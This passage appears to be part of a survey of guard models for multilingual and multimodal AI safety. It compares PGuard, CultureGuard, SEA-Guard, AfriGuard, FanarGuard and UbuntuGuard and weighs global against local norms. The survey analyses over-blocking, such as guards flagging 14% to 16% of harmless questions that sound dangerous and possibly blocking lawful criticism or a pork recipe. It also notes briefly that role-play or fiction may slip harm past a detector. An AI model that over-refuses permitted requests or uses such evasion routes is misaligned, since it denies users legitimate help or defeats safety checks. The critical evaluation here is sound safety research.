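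The list in the card and paper is probably the right one, because Singh and colleagues give separate scores for Thai and Dutch and say that the guard was not trained on Russian. Another page, for developers who use version 3.5 through NVIDIA's online service, still lists nine languages. It also repeats the March model's scores, including 0.73 on XSafety and 0.56 on MM-SafetyBench, so its text seems to be left over from that model.

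The announcement also says that the guard generalises to about 140 languages. That figure comes from the data Google used to pretrain Gemma 3, not from safety training or testing by NVIDIA. The guard scored 0.72 on the LinguaSafe test in Vietnamese and Russian, two languages outside the training set, compared with 0.71 in English. This gives the claim some support, but both languages have plenty of text available. The announcement says less-resourced African languages would benefit, but the published scores for individual languages include none from sub-Saharan Africa.

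### Testing language and pictures together

The multilingual tests listed for Nemotron contain only text, and the picture tests are in English, so none combines a picture with non-English text. This separation is common. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another guard for text and pictures, also evaluates multilingual classification and multimodal safety separately.

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested combined inputs directly, using Lingua-SafetyBench, the ten-language test by Shi and colleagues. Where the harm is in the picture, a third of the pictures are scenes, a third show harmful keywords as writing, and a third combine the two. The writing is in the same language as the question, so these picture-question pairs change language and form together.

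PGuard, developed at Alibaba, is a small module attached to a model that stays fixed. It takes representations from three layers, combines them with weights that can differ for each token, and estimates the probability of 29 kinds of harm. Training determines which layers PGuard uses, whereas OMNIGUARD selects them with the U-Score. One version of PGuard judges each position in the input separately. The other two also combine information from earlier positions, one by keeping running averages and the other by pooling the whole request.

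The table gives results for PGuard attached to Qwen3.5-9B and for three other detectors. HiddenDetect also works inside a model and looks for representations associated with refusal. The share caught is calculated from the formula above, assuming that the test contained no harmless pairs. The last column is an average over three sets of ordinary picture inputs.

| Detector | Design | F1 | Harmful pairs caught | Ordinary inputs flagged |
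|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, pooled | Inside the model | 0.788 | 65% | 0.15% |
| HiddenDetect | Inside the model | 0.761 | 61% | 0.47% |
| PGuard, running averages | Inside the model | 0.753 | 60% | 0.11% |
| PGuard, separate positions | Inside the model | 0.627 | 46% | 0.60% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate guard | 0.509 | 34% | 0.47% |
| LlavaGuard | Separate guard | 0.273 | 16% | 0.99% |

All four detectors inside models beat both separate guards, but the comparison favours the detectors in several ways. Lin and colleagues tuned the thresholds of PGuard and HiddenDetect on other data, while the separate guards ran at their default settings. LlavaGuard was built to judge images, so it was likely to miss harm in the typed question. The comparison also leaves out OMNIGUARD and Nemotron 3.5, and Llama Guard 4 did worse than Nemotron on the picture tests that Singh and colleagues ran.

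On multilingual text, where stronger separate guards were available, PGuard did worse than PolyGuard. The three versions of PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B had F1 scores between 0.825 and 0.834 for requests in 17 languages, compared with 0.869 for PolyGuard. PGuard's advantage on combined inputs may therefore come as much from the choice of guards it was compared with as from its design.

PGuard's low false positive rate on pictures was measured on everyday inputs, so it also needs a harder test. On harmless typed questions that sound dangerous, the same three versions wrongly flagged 14% to 16%, while five separate guards flagged 4% to 10%. If the same happens with pictures, PGuard might often block a medical student who asks about a photograph of a wound.

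A larger underlying model helped two of the three versions. With Qwen3.5-122B, the version that judges positions separately caught about 76% of the harmful pairs instead of 46%, and the one with running averages caught 74% instead of 60%. The pooled version stayed at about 63% to 65%. Better understanding of pictures and languages could explain the two gains, but then it is unclear why the pooled version didn't improve. Lin and colleagues report one score for all ten languages, so detection could be weak in some languages without showing up in these results.

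PGuard is closer to a single detector than OMNIGUARD, because the same module checks typed requests and requests with pictures. But it uses different thresholds for each. In the pooled version on Qwen3.5-9B, the module flags a typed request when the estimated probability of dangerous weapons content reaches 55%, and a request with a picture when it reaches 10%. The same score evidently means different things for the two forms of input. A developer who added speech would probably need a third set of thresholds, and would have to check whether the same thresholds work in every language.

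PGuard slowed the models' text generation by less than 3%, while a second large guard model could raise total computation to 2.7 times that of the unprotected model. But developers must train a new PGuard module for each underlying model, even within the same family, whereas they can keep a separate guard when they replace the model it protects. Lin and colleagues also warn that role-play and fiction may hide harm from the module, and they did not test it against attackers who adapt over several turns. PGuard does not yet cover sound, and Nemotron does not accept it, so neither team tested harmful spoken requests, such as one in Swahili.

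## How can a defence take account of culture?

A detector that works in many languages can still miss harms that English speakers rarely write about. Translated English data, whether used to test or train a guard model, lacks other countries' own frauds, slurs and taboos, such as South Korea's deposit fraud. Translation can also leave the guard too strict. In Nigerian English, to "flash" someone is to ring them and hang up so that they call back, and a guard trained on American usage might treat an offer to flash a colleague as sexual harassment. Yet a review by Krasnodębska and colleagues found that many non-English safety datasets come entirely from automatic translation.

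### How CultureGuard adapts English examples

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), developed at NVIDIA, tries to add local content without local authors. It started with about 30,000 English training examples that already had safety labels and put them through four stages. One example is a question about how to get a fake Social Security card in order to get a job.

In the first stage, a language model separates culture-bound examples from general ones. A question about robbing a house is general because it means much the same anywhere. The question about a Social Security card is culture-bound because the card belongs to the American system. About a quarter of the examples were culture-bound. The researchers checked the sorting with GPT-4o, which gave the same label in 95% of cases.

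In the second stage, another model rewrites each culture-bound example for the target culture, still in English. For India, the question becomes how to get a fake Aadhaar card (an Indian identity card) in order to get a SIM card. Four models then vote on whether the new version is safe, and it is kept only if the majority agrees with the original label. Both questions are about getting a forged document, so the label should still be "unsafe".

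Google Translate then translates the adapted question into Hindi. The researchers chose it partly because, unlike many language models, it does not refuse to translate harmful text.

The last stage translates the Hindi back into English and has an English guard model label the result. If the word "fake" had been lost in translation, the question would become a harmless one about getting an Aadhaar card, and the filter would discard it because the label had changed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a question about picking a lock, which comes back from Hindi as one about opening a lock. Another model scores the quality of each translation and removes the worst.

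The finished dataset has 386,661 examples in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai, including jailbreaks that a language model wrote. Only about 48,000 of the 339,000 training examples (14%) are culture-bound. Joshi and colleagues used the dataset to turn Llama 3.1-8B into a guard model called CultureGuard.

Training on more languages helped up to a point. The researchers trained versions on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each in 17. The average F1 score over four tests rose from 74.6 with two languages to 80.1 with four, then stayed between 79.7 and 80.6. The 17 test languages include the training languages, so part of the early rise may come from training on more of the test languages rather than from better transfer to new ones.

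### What does the adaptation itself add?

Before adding the jailbreaks and the final quality filter, Joshi and colleagues compared a guard trained on plain translations with one trained on adapted and translated examples. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the languages in each test.

| Test | Plain translation | With adaptation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard, requests | 84.84 | 85.58 | +0.74 |
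| CultureGuard, answers | 85.46 | 85.56 | +0.10 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, requests | 74.85 | 78.88 | +4.03 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, answers | 71.38 | 70.82 | −0.56 |
| RTP-LX | 90.39 | 89.87 | −0.52 |
| MultiJail | 92.91 | 93.69 | +0.78 |
| XSafety | 59.88 | 62.90 | +3.02 |
| Aya red-teaming | 93.81 | 94.90 | +1.09 |
| Average | 81.69 | 82.78 | +1.09 |

Most of the gain comes from requests in PolyGuardPrompts and from XSafety. The average gain over the other six rows is only 0.3 points. PolyGuardPrompts and XSafety consist largely of translated English prompts, so they are poor tests of local knowledge. On PolyGuardPrompts requests, the score rose by 3.7 points even in English, where there was nothing to adapt. Adaptation may therefore help mainly by making the training examples more varied. The score fell slightly on RTP-LX, which was designed to cover culturally specific toxicity. The table also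 gives only one score for each version, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

The best evidence of a cultural gain comes from the culture-bound part of CultureGuard's own test, where adaptation raised the score for requests from 93.0 to 94.8 and for answers from 92.7 to 93.3. The gain for requests was largest in Thai (3.4 points) and Hindi (2.3) and smallest in English (0.8), as one would expect if the guard had learned something about local culture. But the same method produced the training and test examples, so the guard may partly have learned patterns in the rewriting model's output.

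PolyGuard, which had no cultural adaptation, scored 95.1 on the same requests, slightly higher than the adapted guard. It may have had an advantage because it was one of the four models that voted on which adapted examples to keep. The adapted guard did much better than PolyGuard on answers, where PolyGuard scored 85.7, but adaptation explains little of that lead because the guard trained on plain translations was also far ahead of PolyGuard.

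CultureGuard's filters also limit it to local versions of harms already in the English data. They keep only examples whose labels match the English originals, so the model can't learn new kinds of harm from them. PolyGuard, which copies labels across translations, has the same limitation.

The adapted requests also lack local wording, because the rewriting happens in English. In one example, a request for insults about Aboriginal Australians becomes a request for insults about the Ainu people of Japan, but it contains no Japanese slur that a guard could learn to recognise. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover such matters of language. They also found that the model sometimes changed nothing or only surface details. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, but no panel of local people rated them.

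### What local authors add

Local people can supply both the missing subjects and the missing judgments. To test guard models, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built *SEA-SafeguardBench*, for which native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries wrote paired safe and harmful prompts about each of 1,338 local subjects, such as a festival or a public figure.

Most guards did well on these prompts. Qwen3Guard, for example, scored 95 out of 100 in the regional languages on the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. Local names evidently cause little trouble when the intent is plain, which may be why CultureGuard gained so little from replacing them.

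Another part of the test covers taboos. Annotators helped list things people should not do in each country, and a language model wrote requests to promote or explain them. Four annotators then labelled each request. Guards and general models scored about 36 points lower on these requests than on general safety prompts, in both English and the regional languages.

Part of that drop reflects the smaller share of harmful items among the taboo prompts, which was 22%, compared with 58% among the general ones. Random guessing scores about the same as that share on this measure, so its score would also fall by about 36 points. The guards were still weak on taboos. In the regional languages, Llama Guard 4 scored 26 points above guessing on the general prompts but only 10 points above it on the taboo ones, where there was more room to do better.

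Telling a model to consider local norms did not reliably help. The instruction raised the score for taboo requests in regional languages by 7.3 points in a model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, but it lowered Llama 3.3-70B's score by 2.7 points and GPT-4o's by 1.5. The instruction apparently helps only models that have already learned the norms.

Native writing is expensive. The project employed 50 students at 18 dollars an hour and produced thousands of examples, whereas developers often train guards on hundreds of thousands. Most regional guards are therefore trained on text written by language models.

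### Guard models for one region

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) present a family of guards for Southeast Asia. They had models write and label 870,000 examples for each of eight languages, with instructions that specified a topic, a country and an imagined person living there. Thirty-two native speakers checked samples and found correct labels and good writing in about 80%, correct labels but weaker writing in 12%, and poor quality in 8%.

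The largest SEA-Guard scored 61.7 on taboo requests in the regional languages, compared with 59.4 for the best existing guard. But Gemma 3-27B, a general model more than twice its size, had scored 65.3 in the earlier tests. SEA-Guard did better than Gemma on answers, scoring 73.2 to 63.9. In preliminary experiments, adding general safety data made SEA-Guard worse at detecting cultural harms, so a developer may have to choose between covering more kinds of harm and detecting local ones accurately.

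*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten languages spoken in Africa, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu. A language model generated situations set in each country covered, with two safe and two unsafe prompts per situation. Three native speakers labelled every prompt, so the labels did not have to follow an English original. Because the safe and unsafe prompts share a setting, a guard cannot do well by flagging every mention of, say, ethnic tension.

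Nearly half of the existing guards had F1 scores of 53 or lower in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the others more often flagged harmless ones. Azime and colleagues also trained a guard with 270 million parameters and report that it is competitive with models up to 30 times its size. It would therefore take little computing power to run, but ShieldGemma 9B, one of the models in the comparison, scored only 53.

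*IndicGuard* (2026) builds on CultureGuard's categories for Indian languages and adds more examples about caste, religious tension and mixed-language speech.

FanarGuard, which works in Arabic and English, gives each answer two scores, one for harmlessness and one for fit with widely shared Arab norms. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) gives the example of an answer that calls frog meat safe to eat and a delicacy, which is harmless but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. A company can set a separate threshold for each score. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes the guard as part of a wider Arabic AI system.

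On more than 1,000 culturally sensitive prompts with answers, FanarGuard's scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.79 points on a five-point scale. The human raters differed from one another by 0.80, and general models given written instructions did somewhat worse, at 0.91. The training data are stricter than these results suggest, because several models rated each answer and Fatehkia and colleagues used the lowest rating for cultural fit, while averaging the ratings for harmlessness. A single strict model could therefore mark an answer as culturally unsuitable.

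Local people contributed to these projects in very different ways:

| Project | Who wrote the cultural examples | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | A model, from English originals | Four models, which had to agree with the original label |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | Native speakers, or a model for the taboo requests | Native speakers |
| SEA-Guard | Models | A model, with samples checked by native speakers |
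| AfriGuard | A model | Native speakers |
| FanarGuard | Models | Models, with human ratings for the test |

### Policies that a guard reads at run time

Some guard models, including Nemotron 3.5, can take a written policy as input along with each conversation. An operator can then change the rules for each country without retraining the guard, and anyone can inspect them.

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in ten African languages. They began with questions that 155 doctors, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals from six African countries had written to expose unsafe behaviour. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for an assistant. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate translated the results. The table gives F1 scores for detecting violations.

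| Model | How it judges | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | Fixed categories | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | Fixed categories | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Written policy | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Written policy | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Written policy | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
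| Llama 3.3-70B | General model | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | General model | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

About half the conversations were bad, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 67. CultureGuard was therefore of little use when both texts were in an African language. It had not been trained on these languages. The best policy-reading guard did much better, but so did general models. Specialised training may therefore matter less than the ability to follow written rules. Most of the stronger models did better when the policy stayed in English, although DynaGuard did better with a translation.

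The test is weaker evidence about culture than its origins suggest. CultureGuard scored 86.8 in English using its own fixed categories, so many violations were probably recognisable without the local rules. GPT-5, rather than the African professionals, wrote those rules. The results show how well models apply a policy, but not whether people in Ghana or Kenya would accept it. Only four native speakers checked the translations, each reviewing 20 examples in one language.

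### Whose norms should apply?

The main argument for one worldwide standard is equal protection. Instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous in Hausa as in English, and a person's safety should not depend on where they live. Uniform rules are also easier to test. Under them, an attacker gains nothing by pretending to be in a more permissive country, and a developer can more easily refuse a government that wants special restrictions. But if American companies write the standard from English examples, it will spread American norms while appearing neutral.

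Abdullahi and colleagues argue for local standards, saying that ideas of harm differ between societies, that laws conflict, and that regions should have some say over what counts as acceptable. In their English tests, models made errors in 6.5% of cases about politics and government and 6.3% of those about culture and religion, compared with 5.7% for health and 5.3% for education. They take this as a sign that the first two subjects depend more on local judgment. A difference of about one percentage point is weak support for this, especially since the models were given the rules.

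A mixed view treats some harms as universal and others as local, as the Aya labels do. It is the most workable of the three, partly because many "cultural" failures involve no conflict of values. Forging an Aadhaar card is wrong for the same reasons as forging a Social Security card, so a guard only needs to recognise the Aadhaar card as an identity document. Values do conflict in cases like frog meat or criticism of a monarch, where people would disagree about the right response even if the guard had all the facts. FanarGuard's two scores suit the mixed view because an operator can be strict about danger and lenient about custom. Local rules could then add restrictions but could not permit help with violence or fraud.

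Even added restrictions can do harm when they follow repressive laws. The SEA-SafeguardBench guidelines count encouraging anything taboo by law or culture as harmful. In Thailand, insulting the royal family is a crime. Criticising the family is legal, according to Tasawong and colleagues, but some Thais consider it inappropriate, and the annotators disagreed about whether requests involving such criticism were safe. A guard that followed the law would help enforce it, and an overcautious one would also block lawful criticism. Policies supplied at run time carry the same risk, because a model that can apply a rule against inciting violence can also apply one against reporting police abuse. A developer could reduce the risk by specifying some kinds of speech that no local policy may block, and by telling users which rule caused a refusal.

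Guards can also stereotype the people they are meant to serve. SEA-Guard is meant to flag prompts that assume all Indonesians are Muslim, but a guard that applies one set of norms to a whole country makes a similar assumption. Fatehkia and colleagues say that FanarGuard does not model differences within Arab societies. With a strict cultural threshold, it might block a pork recipe that a Christian in Cairo asked for. The subjects it covers also include gender equality, minorities and politics, where a user may want to question the majority's norms. The researchers drew these subjects from answers that users had flagged as culturally unsuitable, so the list reflects the concerns of the users who complained.

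Disagreement within a country may be the hardest problem, because it leaves no single correct label. In SEA-SafeguardBench, 52% of the taboo requests were labelled "sensitive", either because most annotators chose that label or because no label had a majority. The annotators were all students at leading universities, and a wider group might have disagreed more. Guards still usually scored sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

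The main scoring counts a sensitive request as safe, because a model can answer it with care, but counts a sensitive answer as harmful. A guard therefore scores better if it blocks answers that local people disagree about. Tasawong and colleagues also report results without the sensitive items, but that removes the cases where cultural judgment matters most.
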